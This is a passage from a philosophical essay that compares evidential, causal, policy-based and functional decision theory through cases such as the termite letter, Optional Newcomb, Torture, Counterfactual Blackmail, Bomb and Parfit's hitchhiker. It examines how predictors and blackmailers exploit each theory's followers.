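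If the sender doesn't simulate, only the real homeowner reads a letter, so she knows she is real and EDT recommends paying, as before. If she trusts his accuracy but is unsure about his method, even a halfer who cares about the real homeowner will refuse only if she is at least about 95 per cent confident that he simulates. If she accepts Neal's claim that nearly perfect prediction requires simulation, she can be that confident about a nearly perfect sender. But a sender who is right only a little more than half the time can still get $1,000 from her, and he can reach that accuracy with statistics rather than simulation.

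### Applying EDT to policies

An evidentialist can refuse without any doubts about who she is if she evaluates policies instead of acts. Let π be a policy such as "pay if a letter comes". Its expected utility, judged before any letter, is:

Expected utility of π = Σ Pr(K | π) × u(π, K)

This is the evidentialist's formula with a policy instead of an act. Before a letter comes, her policy is no evidence about termites, so Pr(termites | π) is 1 per cent whether she plans to pay or to refuse. Planning to pay only adds the cost of the payments, so EDT applied to policies recommends refusing.

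Applying EDT to policies still differs from CDT. Suppose Newcomb's predictor has already filled the boxes, and the chooser selects a policy before she sees them. Planning to take one box is still evidence that the million is there, so an evidentialist plans to take one box and a causalist plans to take both. An evidentialist who applies EDT to policies therefore gets the million in Newcomb's problem and keeps her $1,000 when the termite letter comes, which the tickle defence could not achieve.

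It is harder to say whether this is still EDT. The formula uses conditional probabilities and not causes, which many people find attractive. But EDT as usually stated ranks the available acts by everything the agent knows when she chooses. A homeowner who keeps to her policy of refusing sets aside the most relevant thing she knows, that a letter has come. If the sender is perfect, she refuses to pay $1,000 even though she expects refusing to go with a loss of $1,000,000. Once she opens the letter, ordinary EDT recommends abandoning the policy, unless she has already done something that stops her.

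In this case an evidentialist would want her later self to follow the policy, and one might hope to justify the policy on that basis. But Finnveden, in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, argues that an evidentialist can want her later self to follow a different policy. He considers Alice, an evidentialist who can shape how her successor will decide, and sets cases of prediction aside. Alice wants her successor to benefit the agents whose choices are correlated with Alice's own. The most natural version of "updateless EDT" would instead have the successor do whatever looks best by Alice's original beliefs, given that the successor does it. This takes account of the agents correlated with the successor, who may be different people. So even an evidentialist who could design her successor freely might not give it EDT applied to policies.

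Anyone who judges policies from an earlier standpoint also has to say which standpoint. The choice makes no difference for the termite letter, because refusing is the better plan at every moment before the letter comes, unless termites are certain. In other problems the answer can change with each piece of information the agent sets aside, and the formula does not determine how much she should set aside.

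### Accepting that she should pay

The evidentialist's remaining option is to accept that the homeowner should pay. She has received a letter, and recipients who pay turn out to have sound houses, so if she pays, she will be glad to learn that she did. Someone taking bets on the recipients' finances would want to know who had paid. Under EDT, the homeowner uses the same probabilities about herself that a well-informed stranger would use, and it is hard to see why she should base her choice on worse ones.

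Lewis said that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational", and Isaacs and Levinstein quote him with approval. The comparison is not entirely fair to the homeowner. An ostrich with its head in the sand avoids evidence, which is a poor way to manage the news. A woman who deletes a message from her bank has as much reason as before to think she is overdrawn, because she knows why the message is gone. The homeowner who pays ignores no evidence. Her confidence that the house is sound is fully justified, and with a perfect sender it is always correct.

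A critic may answer that the homeowner is in the same position as the chooser whose friend can see inside the opaque box, since anyone who had inspected the house would advise her to keep her money, whatever he had found. Neal reports Arif Ahmed's reply to the argument about Newcomb's problem. Ahmed holds that the chooser faces a different problem once she gets the information, because her act is then no longer a sign of something she doesn't know. So an act that is rational before the inspection can be irrational after it. Ahmed says that anyone who denies this is assuming that only causes matter, which evidentialists reject.

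This reply is consistent, but the verdict is less comfortable to accept if the sender comes back. Suppose termites have a fresh 1 per cent chance of arriving each year, and the sender checks the house and applies his rule every year. Over thirty years, a homeowner who always pays expects to pay $29,700, and she expects as much termite damage as a neighbour who always refuses. She may know that her willingness to pay brings most of the letters. But each time she opens one, she follows EDT in comparing a loss of $1,000 with a loss of $1,000,000, and she pays again.

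A variant of the case shows that this comparison is incomplete. Once a year, a sender writes to every homeowner, having first put termites into the houses of those he predicted would refuse to pay. People who pay this sender do suffer less termite damage than people who refuse. A causalist still refuses, because paying can't change whether the termites are already in his house, and he loses $1,000,000 a year. Many people who would never pay the original sender will feel that they should pay this one.

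An evidentialist who has opened her letter calculates the same losses for both senders, $1,000 if she pays and $1,000,000 if she refuses. But a general willingness to pay protects her house from the second sender, while it only brings her more letters from the first. Someone who accepts the verdict that she should pay has to say that this difference is irrelevant once the envelope is open. Comparing policies takes the difference into account, which gives a sympathetic evidentialist a reason to prefer that approach to defending the payment.

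### Whether the case is unfair

An evidentialist may say that the sender of the termite letter is like a demon who fines every evidentialist. Such a demon would show nothing about EDT, since any decision rule does badly against someone determined to punish those who follow it.

*Functional Decision Theory* offers a test for complaints like this. A problem is fair if the outcome depends on how the agent behaves and not on the procedure she uses to decide. The termite letter passes because the sender would treat a causalist who paid out of superstition exactly as he treats an evidentialist.

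Passing this test doesn't show that losing is irrational. Suppose a second predictor fines people $2,000 if he foresees that they would refuse the termite letter. He too responds only to behaviour, and refusers now do worse on average than payers. With enough money and a good predictor, one can fairly make almost any act expensive, in this sense of "fairly". Whether the agent's rule takes account of the expense is more telling. Someone who compares policies starts paying when she hears about the fine and stops when it is abolished. An evidentialist who has received a letter pays whether or not there is a fine, so she cannot blame her losses to the original sender on a penalty aimed at what she does.

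Newcomb's problem also passes the test, which is awkward for any causalist who wants to use the test against EDT. Followers of functional decision theory don't have this difficulty, because they do well in both problems.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects to the standard that makes this possible. On his reading, Yudkowsky and Soares judge whether a pattern of behaviour is rational by how good it is for the agent, so they count leaving the $1,000 behind as rational even when both boxes are transparent. Schwarz thinks a victim of ordinary blackmail should pay, even though being known to pay may attract more blackmailers. That view is consistent with condemning payment for the termite letter, because an ordinary blackmailer keeps the secret as a result of being paid, whereas the homeowner's $1,000 has no effect on whether her house has termites.

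## Bets and paid options on which evidentialists lose

The sender of the termite letter gets money from an evidentialist by controlling what she learns before she acts. A bookmaker could try something similar by making true announcements about her bets, and an experimenter could charge her for withholding information from her. Critics of EDT have used cases like these to direct the taunt "Why ain'cha rich?" at evidentialists, who are usually the ones making it.

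### Backing the weaker team

In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) imagines an evidentialist called Mary who bets on a long series of baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox. She knows that the Yankees win 90 per cent of the games. She must take exactly one of two bets on each game.

| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | Wins $1 | Loses $2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | Loses $1 | Wins $2 |

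If Mary knows nothing more, betting on the Yankees is worth 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2, or 70 cents. Betting on the Red Sox is worth minus 70 cents. EDT and CDT both recommend the Yankees.

Just before each bet, however, a perfect predictor of her choices and of the games tells her whether she will win or lose. If he says she will win, she would win $1 by backing the Yankees and $2 by backing the Red Sox. If he says she will lose, she would lose $2 on the Yankees and only $1 on the Red Sox. She therefore backs the Red Sox in every game and loses an average of 70 cents a game, when she could have made an average of 70 cents by ignoring the predictor.

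A causalist holds the result of the game fixed, because his bet can't affect it. If he has no idea which way he will bet, he learns nothing about which team will win from hearing whether he will win his bet. He stays 90 per cent confident in the Yankees, backs them every time and gains an average of 70 cents per bet.

Arntzenius admits in a footnote that the causalist must have no beliefs about how he will bet, and Wells shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose the causalist knows that he always backs the Yankees. When the predictor says he will lose, he can infer that the Red Sox will win, and he would rather back them. But if he expects to back the Red Sox, the same announcement implies that the Yankees will win, and he would rather back them instead. Like Tereza choosing between Damascus and Aleppo, he wants to do whatever he expects not to do. A causalist who understands himself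 therefore can't count on making 70 cents a game. He would pay a small fee before the series to silence the predictor if he could, and so would Mary. Both would then back the Yankees throughout and end up equally rich.

Mary's losses also depend on her having to bet. If she could sit out a game after hearing that she was going to lose, she would, since losing nothing is better than losing $1.

### Which bets to count

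Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, raise two objections. One is that the example is subtly incoherent, for reasons they draw from Michael Dummett's discussion of when someone can coherently believe that her acts affect the past. One difficulty of this general kind arises with a perverse bettor, who backs the Yankees whenever she hears that she will win and the Red Sox whenever she hears that she will lose. If the Red Sox are going to win, the predictor cannot tell her anything true. If he says she will win, she backs the Yankees and loses, and if he says she will lose, she backs the Red Sox and wins. He can be a perfect predictor only for people who don't bet like this. Mary doesn't create this problem, because she backs the Red Sox whatever he says, but it is less clear that she can treat his announcement as settled while she considers every way of responding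 to it.

Their other objection is that Arntzenius averages over the wrong population of bets. Wells explains that before the announcement, Mary expects to do worse by backing the Red Sox, but EDT favours the Yankees at that point. After the announcement, EDT favours the Red Sox, and she expects to do better by backing them. Among bettors told they will win, Red Sox backers win $2 and Yankees backers $1. Among those told they will lose, Red Sox backers lose $1 and Yankees backers $2. So EDT never recommends a bet that Mary expects to do worse at the time. The average loss of 70 cents comes only from pooling bets that followed different announcements.

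In *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Ahmed similarly argues that "foreseeable" should refer to what the agent can foresee from her evidence when she chooses. Schwarz objects that this amounts to judging decision rules by whether they agree with EDT. Schwarz's own standard of comparison is close to that of the two-boxer in Gallow's dialogue, and he admits that he can't justify it without begging the question either.

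Mary still loses money, and she could have predicted that she would. Ahmed and Price's objection about populations doesn't change this, but it does show that her losses come from a series of bets, each of which an evidentialist can defend on the evidence Mary had when she made it. An evidentialist can defend the homeowner's payment in the same way once the letter has arrived.

### Paying not to look

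In a simpler case, an evidentialist pays to avoid free information. In Optional Newcomb, as Isaacs and Levinstein describe it, the chooser faces the usual two boxes, but the experimenters will show her what is in the opaque box before she chooses unless she pays them $1. The predictor is very good at foreseeing both whether she will pay and how many boxes she will take.

An evidentialist works backwards from her final choice. If she lets the experimenters show her what is in the opaque box, she will take both boxes whatever she sees, because together they hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. The predictor has then very probably left the opaque box empty. If she pays, she won't know what is in it when she chooses. She will then take only that box and very probably find the million, so she pays.

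Wells calculates how much an evidentialist would pay not to look. If the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, she values one-boxing at $900,000 and two-boxing at $101,000, so she would pay up to $799,000. A causalist would pay nothing to avoid looking, because he will take both boxes either way.

She is guarding against her own later choice. When she decides whether to pay, she thinks taking one box is better, but she knows she will change her mind if she looks. If she could commit to taking one box whatever she saw, she would do that and keep her dollar.

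Arntzenius traces the evidentialist's change of mind to the probabilities that EDT uses. A rational person's ordinary probability for a claim must equal the average of the probabilities she might have after learning more, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. If she is 60 per cent confident of rain before hearing a forecast, her expected confidence afterwards must also be 60 per cent. Probabilities conditional on her own acts don't have to meet this requirement. Before looking, the evidentialist thinks the million is 90 per cent likely if she takes one box and 10 per cent likely if she takes two. After looking, its probability is 0 for both acts or 1 for both. The gap of 80 percentage points, which was her whole reason for taking one box, is therefore sure to disappear. A causalist never has such a gap, because he uses the same probability of the million for both acts.

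Arntzenius thinks it is irrational for an agent to foresee that new evidence alone will reverse her preferences. He compares the agent's later self to a friend who started with the same beliefs and desires but has since learned more. He thinks anyone should take such a friend's advice, so the agent should also trust her later self. An evidentialist can reply that in this case she expects to be much richer if the friend says nothing.

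Optional Newcomb gives little support to the first step of the argument from exploitation, that followers of EDT foreseeably lose to someone who knows their rule. The evidentialist who pays $1 still expects to leave with nearly $800,000 more than the causalist. Someone who looked and then took only the opaque box would do better than both, but EDT and CDT agree that she should have taken the $1,000 too. Followers of FDT can therefore call the fee a waste, but causalists can't easily do so by pointing to their own winnings. The experimenters don't profit either, because even if they charged the full $799,000, they would on average pay out $101,000 more than they collected.

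### A coin toss and a light

Wells wanted a case in which causalists end up richer and the evidentialist can't blame her opportunities. He returns to his game in which a fair coin puts either a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice in a box, and the chooser can take the box for free or buy it for $3,000. After the coin has settled what is in the box, a predictor forecasts whether she will buy it, and then sets a light as follows:

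- If the box holds the cheque and he expects her to take it for free, he turns the light on.
- If the box holds the invoice and he expects her to buy it, he leaves the light off.
- Otherwise, he tosses another coin to decide.

She can look at the light for free before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking. The table gives an evidentialist's expected results once she has looked, if the predictor is perfect.

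| | Buys the box | Takes it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | Gains $3,000 | Gains $2,667 |
| Light off | Loses $3,667 | Loses $4,000 |

If the light is on and she buys the box, the predictor must have expected her to buy it. He would then have left the light off if the box had held the invoice, so it holds the cheque, and she gains $3,000 after paying for it. If she takes the box for free with the light on, there is a one-third chance that it holds the invoice, so she expects to gain only $2,667. Similar reasoning favours buying when the light is off, so she buys the box either way.

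Before looking, she expects to lose $2,000 on average if she buys and to gain $1,000 on average if she takes the box for free, as in the simpler game, because the coin is fair whether or not she buys. She knows that looking will lead her to buy, so she pays $2,000 not to look and then takes the box for free. She loses $1,000 on average. A causalist looks at the light, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average. The evidentialist ends up $2,000 poorer than the causalist however the coin lands.

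The case improves on the baseball bets, because the causalist's choice doesn't depend on what he expects himself to do. Taking the box for free is $3,000 better than buying it, whatever it contains. The critic can also point out that the person running the game makes an average of $1,000 from each evidentialist and loses $1,000 to each causalist. But the case requires a very good predictor, who with these sums must be right about 97 per cent of the time. If he were right only 95 per cent of the time, an evidentialist who looked would take the box for free, so she would have no reason to pay the fee.

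Wells considers the reply that an evidentialist loses only because she can't commit herself in advance to looking and then taking the box for free. He answers that the causalist can't commit himself either, but doesn't lose anything as a result. Since neither can commit in advance, that inability doesn't explain why only the evidentialist pays.

Ahmed (2020), in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, denies that Wells has described a decision problem in which evidentialists do worse than causalists who have the same opportunities. He argues that the example could represent any of four problems, and that evidentialists do at least as well as causalists in each, although the evidentialists typically have better opportunities to make money. He also offers a case in which causalists have the same opportunities as evidentialists and end up poorer.

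Ahmed's main complaint, as Weatherson explains it, is that the evidentialist and the causalist don't face the same problem, because they have different evidence about what looking would lead to. When deciding whether to pay the fee, the evidentialist expects to follow EDT after seeing the light, while the causalist expects to follow CDT. Isaacs and Levinstein accept this criticism, though they are not sympathetic to EDT. It gains some support from the fact, which Weatherson notes, that a causalist who believed he was about to become an evidentialist would pay the fee too. Paying is a sensible precaution for anyone who expects to buy the box after looking. The critic should therefore object to the purchase, and the evidentialist can reply, as Mary did, that among people who have seen the same light, those who buy do better on average.

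Weatherson still thinks Wells's argument works. In Newcomb's problem, the causalist expects an empty box and the evidentialist expects a full one, so they too have different beliefs about the problem they face. If such differences make it unfair to compare their winnings, evidentialists can't use the comparison to support one-boxing. He adds that his own game of announcing Up or Down isn't open to Ahmed's complaint. Everybody knows that every chooser announces Up on heads, so when the coin lands tails, evidentialists and followers of Gallow's theory have the same beliefs about the rest of the game.

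Ahmed's answer also matters less to an evidentialist who is wondering whether to keep following EDT. She expects to buy the box after looking only because she follows EDT. Wells points out that if she could ensure that she followed CDT throughout the game, EDT would recommend that she do so.

### Paying for more red lights

Isaacs and Levinstein think the best case against EDT doesn't need a predictor. In their example, Torture, captors privately toss a fair coin. On heads, they will eventually release their prisoner, John, and on tails, they will torture him. First, they keep him in a cell for two rounds and show him a red or green light in each. Each light has a 90 per cent chance of being red on tails and a 10 per cent chance on heads. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to guarantee that the light in any later round will also be red. The captors then erase his memory. He is certain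 that he makes the same choice every time he sees red. He now sees a red light and doesn't know which round it is.

Paying can't change how the coin landed, so CDT and FDT both recommend that he keep his dollar. An evidentialist considers what paying would indicate. If John refuses, he has a 90 per cent chance of torture. If he pays, the second light is red. If the first light was also red, the second was sure to be red, so it carries no information and his chance of torture is 90 per cent. If the first was green, the two lights cancel out and his chance is 50 per cent. Since he can't rule out that the first was green, his chance of torture is below 90 per cent if he pays. If he dreads torture enough, EDT recommends that he pay.

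An evidentialist can avoid paying by adopting a disputed view about how John should learn from the light when he doesn't know which round it is. On this view, he learns from seeing red only that it happens at least once. People who pay and people who refuse are equally likely to see red at least once, because paying affects the lights only after a red one has appeared. His chance of torture is then about 84 per cent whether or not he pays, so he keeps his dollar. The halfers who refused to pay for the termite letter reasoned the same way.

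Isaacs and Levinstein block this escape by making one light bright and the other dim, with a second fair coin deciding the order. John then never has the same experience twice, so he no longer needs to settle the dispute. Suppose he sees a dim red light. To find his chance of torture, he divides the probability of tails together with a dim red light by the probability of a dim red light:

If he pays: 0.4725 ÷ 0.545 ≈ 0.867

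If he refuses: 0.45 ÷ 0.5 = 0.9

The difference is about 3.3 percentage points. Even if John has to pay in both rounds, EDT recommends paying if avoiding torture is worth more than about $61 to him. The captors could therefore charge an evidentialist who fears torture far more than $1.

John gains nothing by paying. Imagine 1,000 prisoners who always pay when they see red and 1,000 who never do, with the coin landing tails for half of each group.

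| | Always pay | Never pay |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoners whom the captors torture | 500 | 500 |
| Red lights these prisoners see | 945 | 900 |
| Red lights the other prisoners see | 145 | 100 |
| Share of red lights that precede torture | 86.7% | 90% |

The captors torture 500 prisoners in each group, but the payers have also handed over $1,090. The money bought only 90 extra red lights, half of which appear to prisoners who will go free, so a red light is now slightly weaker evidence of torture.

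Isaacs and Levinstein compare John to someone who gets migraines and subscribes to a service that warns her of each one the day before. For an extra fee, the service will also send her false warnings at random. An evidentialist would see no point in paying for future false warnings, since they wouldn't prevent headaches. But if she has just received a warning, she would be glad to learn that she had paid for false ones in the past. If paying now is evidence that she paid then, EDT can tell her to pay.

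John's memory loss isn't essential. Some philosophers regard forgetting as a failure of rationality, so Isaacs and Levinstein suggest replacing his two rounds with twins who are sure to make the same choices. John also doesn't have to be certain that he makes the same choice in both rounds, although certainty makes the calculation easier. But he must be unsure which round he is in. In the version with bright and dim lights, Isaacs and Levinstein regard this uncertainty as no stranger than not knowing what time it is, because John has the same number of experiences whatever happens.

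The tickle defence doesn't help either, because John's choice is evidence about what he does in the other round whatever his motives are. Isaacs and Levinstein concede that requiring ratifiable acts would plausibly change EDT's verdict, but they are sceptical of that requirement because it sometimes forbids every option, as it did for Tereza.

Torture supports the first step of the argument from exploitation better than the other cases do. Mary has to bet, and Wells's chooser has to take the box on one set of terms or the other. John receives a real offer, since he can decline it and be no worse off than if the captors had never made it. The captors only need to know that he follows EDT and fears torture. They don't need to predict his choice or arrange for his payment to coincide with good fortune. John also can't say, as the evidentialist in Optional Newcomb can, that paying stops him from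 making a worse choice later, because nothing he does later could save him.

An evidentialist may still answer that John should compare himself with others who have just seen a red light, since they share his evidence. Among them, payers are less likely to face torture than refusers. The homeowner with the termite letter made a similar comparison, but each homeowner received only one letter. Here, a prisoner who sees red twice is counted twice, and John's dollar improves the figures only because some prisoners who would otherwise have been counted once are counted twice.

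## A threat made only to those predicted to pay

A causalist keeps her money when the termite letter comes, because paying can't change whether her house has termites. Soares and Fallenstein also describe a blackmailer whose victim can prevent the harm by paying, and a causalist pays him, as an evidentialist does.

They call the case Counterfactual Blackmail. The victim is again a program that trades on the stock market, and a researcher again has its source code and can predict it perfectly. This time he has written a computer virus that would crash the market, costing him and the program at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus stays inactive for a day and then goes off unless the program pays $100 million. The researcher hates risk, so he releases the virus only if he is quite sure that the program will pay. He then sends a message proving that the virus is in place and demanding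 the money.

*Functional Decision Theory* contains a similar case, Mechanical Blackmail, with smaller sums. The blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her victim. She has written a program that will publish it, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them, unless the victim wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program once it starts, and she runs it only if she predicts that the victim will pay.

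Unlike the sender of the termite letter, these blackmailers make real threats, and they need their machinery to make those threats credible. If the researcher could call off the virus, he would want to do so after a refusal, because letting it go off would cost him $150 million and gain him nothing. The program might then doubt his threat. A virus he can't stop is a commitment, a step that fixes what he will do later even if he would then prefer otherwise.

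### Why both theories recommend paying

Suppose the message has arrived. Under CDT, the program takes the virus as given and compares the effects of paying and refusing. Paying costs $100 million and refusing causes a loss of at least $150 million, so it pays. Under EDT, it compares the losses it should expect given the message and each act. The figures are the same, so it also pays. The two theories agree because the program already knows that the virus is in place, which is the only relevant fact it can't influence.

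The researcher can work this out too, so he releases the virus against both causalists and evidentialists, and each loses $100 million. He leaves alone any program that would refuse to pay, so it loses nothing.

If it counts against a theory that its followers foreseeably lose to someone who knows their decision rule, then this case counts against CDT as much as against EDT. Someone who switched from EDT to CDT because of the termite letter would be no safer from the researcher. A critic can still use the case against EDT, but only if he recommends some third theory.

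### Refusals that a perfect predictor rules out

There is a difficulty in the evidentialist's calculation. If the researcher never makes a mistake, no program both receives his message and refuses, so that combination has probability zero. The usual definition of conditional probability is a ratio:

Pr(X | Y) = Pr(X and Y) ÷ Pr(Y)

The ratio is undefined when Pr(Y) is zero, so we seem unable to use EDT to work out how good refusing would be. This problem doesn't arise with the termite letter, because its sender writes to some people who will refuse.

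*Functional Decision Theory* formulates EDT so that the agent ignores any act with probability zero. The program then pays because it has nothing to compare paying with. This formulation has odd results. An evidentialist who is certain that she will take $1 when she could have $100 takes the $1, since she can't evaluate the alternative. She could end up doing almost anything, provided she was already certain that she would do it.

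Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, rejects this reading of EDT. He sees no reason to think that an act with an expected utility must be preferred to one without, and he points out that many writers on probability think conditioning on something with probability zero can sometimes be defined. One can treat conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them as ratios of unconditional probabilities. The program can then calculate what it would lose if it had the message and refused, which is $150 million given the design of the virus.

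A simpler assumption is that the researcher occasionally makes mistakes. Refusing then has a small positive probability, and EDT recommends paying to avoid the larger loss. Soares and Fallenstein object to such remedies because an improbable act may be a sign of something irrelevant. Suppose a cosmic ray very occasionally makes someone do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and she then needs a $1,000 check-up. If she is nearly certain to take $1 when she could have $100, taking the $100 would be a sign that a ray has hit her, so EDT recommends taking the $1. This is a real worry about EDT, but it makes no difference to the blackmail case, because the virus would still go off whether a refusal indicated a mistake by the researcher or a fault in the program's circuits.

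### Choosing the policy first

Under policy selection, the program refuses because it evaluates its two possible policies for responding to the message before taking the message into account.

| Policy | What the researcher does | Program's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pay if the message comes | Predicts payment and releases the virus | $100 million |
| Refuse if the message comes | Predicts refusal and does nothing | $0 |

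The program chooses to refuse. If a message comes anyway, it looks up its policy for that case and refuses.

Soares and Fallenstein observe that CDT itself recommends this policy of refusing to someone building a program that might face the researcher, although it would recommend that the program pay once the virus was in place. They also argue that choosing policies can't put an agent at a disadvantage, as judged beforehand. A policy can specify any response to each observation, so the agent can choose one that includes whatever it would have done by reasoning after the observation.

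It still seems strange for the program to see the virus and act as though it might not be there. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that, in a sense, the program acts as if it can't tell whether it is really seeing the virus or is only part of the researcher's prediction. To make that prediction, the researcher has to work out what the program would do if it saw the virus.

For a causalist, this reasoning works only if her choice of policy can affect the prediction. If the researcher has already based his prediction on an old copy of her code, she will treat the prediction as fixed and prefer a policy of paying. This matters when an agent is thinking about changing her rule.

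### How FDT leads to refusal

Followers of FDT don't need their choice to cause the prediction. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* explains why with the example of a calculator. If someone predicts that the calculator will show 76 for 34 + 42, the prediction and the display both depend on the addition function, although neither causes the other. Likewise, the blackmailer's prediction and the victim's choice both depend on the victim's decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence.

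MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, introduces a dagger to write the theory as a formula. Let Pr(O † A) be the probability that outcome O would come about if the agent's procedure gave the answer A in her situation, and let U(O) be the utility of O. Then, in a slightly adapted form:

FDT: expected utility of A = Σ Pr(O † A) × U(O)

In Mechanical Blackmail, a victim who follows FDT refuses to pay when she receives the letter. She reasons that if her decision procedure led her to pay in response to such a letter, the blackmailer would foresee this and run the program, and she would lose $1,000. If it led her to refuse, the blackmailer would foresee that and never run the program, so she would lose nothing.

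As with the termite letter, a follower of FDT still considers possibilities in which no letter came. The letter's arrival only means that she is now settling what her procedure does when a letter arrives. Schwarz points out that, oddly, FDT can evaluate an act solely by situations in which the agent doesn't perform it. With a perfect predictor, refusing looks good because no demand would be made, so she would have nothing to refuse.

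Soares and Fallenstein show how a program could reach the same answer by searching for proofs. They use updateless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT that Wei Dai proposed in 2009. The program receives a description of its own code and its surroundings, and a list of possible outcomes from best to worst, which here are $0, −$100 million and −$150 million.

It starts with 0, the best outcome, and looks for a policy that provably leads there. Paying doesn't, because the researcher would foresee the payment and make his threat. The program then finds that refusing leads to 0, since the copy of the program that he studies would also refuse and he would never make the threat. It stops there, without comparing −100 with −150, which is the only comparison that matters to a causalist who has received the message.

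### How accurate the blackmailer must be

Refusing isn't the better policy against every blackmailer. Suppose the researcher correctly predicts a proportion r of the programs that would pay and the same proportion of those that would refuse. He threatens a payer whenever he is right about it and a refuser whenever he is wrong. In millions of dollars:

Payer's expected loss: 100r

Refuser's expected loss: 150(1 − r)

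The two are equal when r is 0.6. Above that, refusing is the better policy.

| Researcher's accuracy | Payer's expected loss | Refuser's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $50 million | $75 million |
| 60% | $60 million | $60 million |
| 90% | $90 million | $15 million |
| 99% | $99 million | $1.5 million |

If the researcher makes one kind of mistake more often than the other, a single accuracy figure isn't enough to show whether refusing is better. Refusing is better when he threatens refusers less than two-thirds as often as payers, because the demand is two-thirds of the damage. In Mechanical Blackmail, the demand is a thousandth of the damage, so refusing is better only if the blackmailer threatens refusers less than a thousandth as often as payers. If she is equally accurate for both groups, her accuracy must exceed about 99.9 per cent for refusing to be better.

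*Functional Decision Theory* considers a blackmailer who always threatens payers but sometimes threatens a refuser by mistake. If the chance of that mistake is 0.09 per cent, refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so FDT recommends refusing. The paper adds that FDT recommends paying if the chance of error is 0.011 per cent. This must be a slip for 0.11 per cent, since at 0.011 per cent refusing would cost only $110 on average.

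The researcher gains $100 million if the program pays and loses $150 million if it refuses, so releasing the virus is profitable on average only if he is more than 60 per cent confident of payment. If half of all programs would pay, he can have exactly that confidence in a prediction of payment when his predictions are 60 per cent accurate. In such a population, refusing becomes the better policy at the same level of accuracy that makes the blackmail profitable.

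This match disappears if most programs would pay. If 90 per cent would, a bolder researcher could threaten all of them without predicting anything and still make $75 million per program on average. A program that refused would then lose $150 million, while one that paid would lose $100 million. Policy selection and FDT would both recommend paying him, because refusing would not prevent the threat.

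EDT and CDT recommend paying after the message whatever the researcher's accuracy. Between 50 and 60 per cent, that is also the better policy.

### Victims who have already received the threat

Schwarz asks the reader to imagine that she has committed an indiscretion that would ruin her if it became public. A blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. He predicts his victims' responses extremely reliably, but not infallibly. She is certain that she will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing won't discourage future blackmailers. Schwarz thinks she should obviously pay. FDT tells her to refuse because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz can't see how that is relevant, since "[n]ot being blackmailed isn't on the table" once she is being blackmailed.

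A reader of Schwarz's post replied that FDT does recommend paying a fallible blackmailer if the demand is small enough. That is true, but Schwarz needs only one case in which the blackmailer is reliable enough for FDT to recommend refusing. If the demand is $1 and ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, the blackmailer must threaten refusers less than a millionth as often as payers. Probably no real blackmailer is that reliable, but FDT is supposed to apply to such a case, and there it recommends accepting ruin to save a dollar.

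MacAskill makes a similar objection with a case called Bomb, which involves no blackmail. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes that box. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in the left box because a simulation of the agent took the right one. If the simulation had taken the left box, there would be no bomb. The predictor's error rate was one in a trillion trillion, and the agent is the last person in the universe, so nobody will predict her choices again.

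FDT recommends the left box. If the agent's procedure chose it, the predictor would almost certainly have put no bomb there, and the agent would save $100. It recommends the right box only if burning to death is worse for her than losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars. EDT and CDT both recommend the right box because she can see the bomb in the left box.

MacAskill bases his objection on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain of her situation and of the outcome of each act should choose the act with the highest utility. A program that has received the researcher's message, and knows it will lose $100 million by paying and $150 million by refusing, should therefore pay.

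Defenders of FDT answer that refusers rarely get into this position. If a researcher who is right 90 per cent of the time faces 1,000 programs that would pay and 1,000 that would refuse, he threatens 900 of the payers, who lose $90 billion in total, and 100 of the refusers, who lose $15 billion. Some defenders conclude that Schwarz is complaining about an impossible situation, because a perfect predictor would never threaten a refuser. That reply fails because the blackmailer in his case is fallible. Each of the 100 refusers is threatened and would have lost $50 million less by paying.

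In a comment that a reader quoted to Schwarz, another defender suggests that the victim may be only a hypothetical person in the blackmailer's reasoning, and that her decision determines whether she is real. Schwarz replies that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. I think he is right, but if the blackmailer predicts by simulating the victim, she may wonder, like the homeowner with the termite letter, whether she is the simulation.

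FDT's defenders have a better reply in a case that Derek Parfit devised. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if she will pay him $1,000 when they arrive. He can tell with 99 per cent accuracy whether she is lying. Under both EDT and CDT, she should keep her money once she is in the city. If she follows either theory and knows that she does, she can't honestly promise to pay, so he very probably leaves her to die. Many people think she should pay. But if she cares only about her own survival and money, paying violates Guaranteed Payoffs, since she is already safe and certain of what each act will cost her.

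*Functional Decision Theory* acknowledges that moral feeling may affect people's judgement here, because the driver saved her life. A blackmailer deserves no gratitude. Even so, people who reject FDT because of Bomb should check whether they would accept what their principle implies about the driver.

### Judging an act or a disposition

Both sides can accept that, among programs that have received the message, payers do better by $50 million. They can also accept that refusers do better when we count all programs, including those the researcher leaves alone, if he is accurate enough. Schwarz and MacAskill judge the victim's act by its consequences in the situation she is in. Defenders of FDT judge it by the consequences of being disposed to act that way, including the threats that the disposition attracts or prevents.

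MacAskill objects that Yudkowsky and Soares conflate these standards. In chess, whoever gives checkmate wins, but a beginner plays better by following rules of thumb than by thinking only about checkmate. So showing that followers of FDT end up richer doesn't show that each of their acts is right. Parfit made a similar argument against Gauthier.

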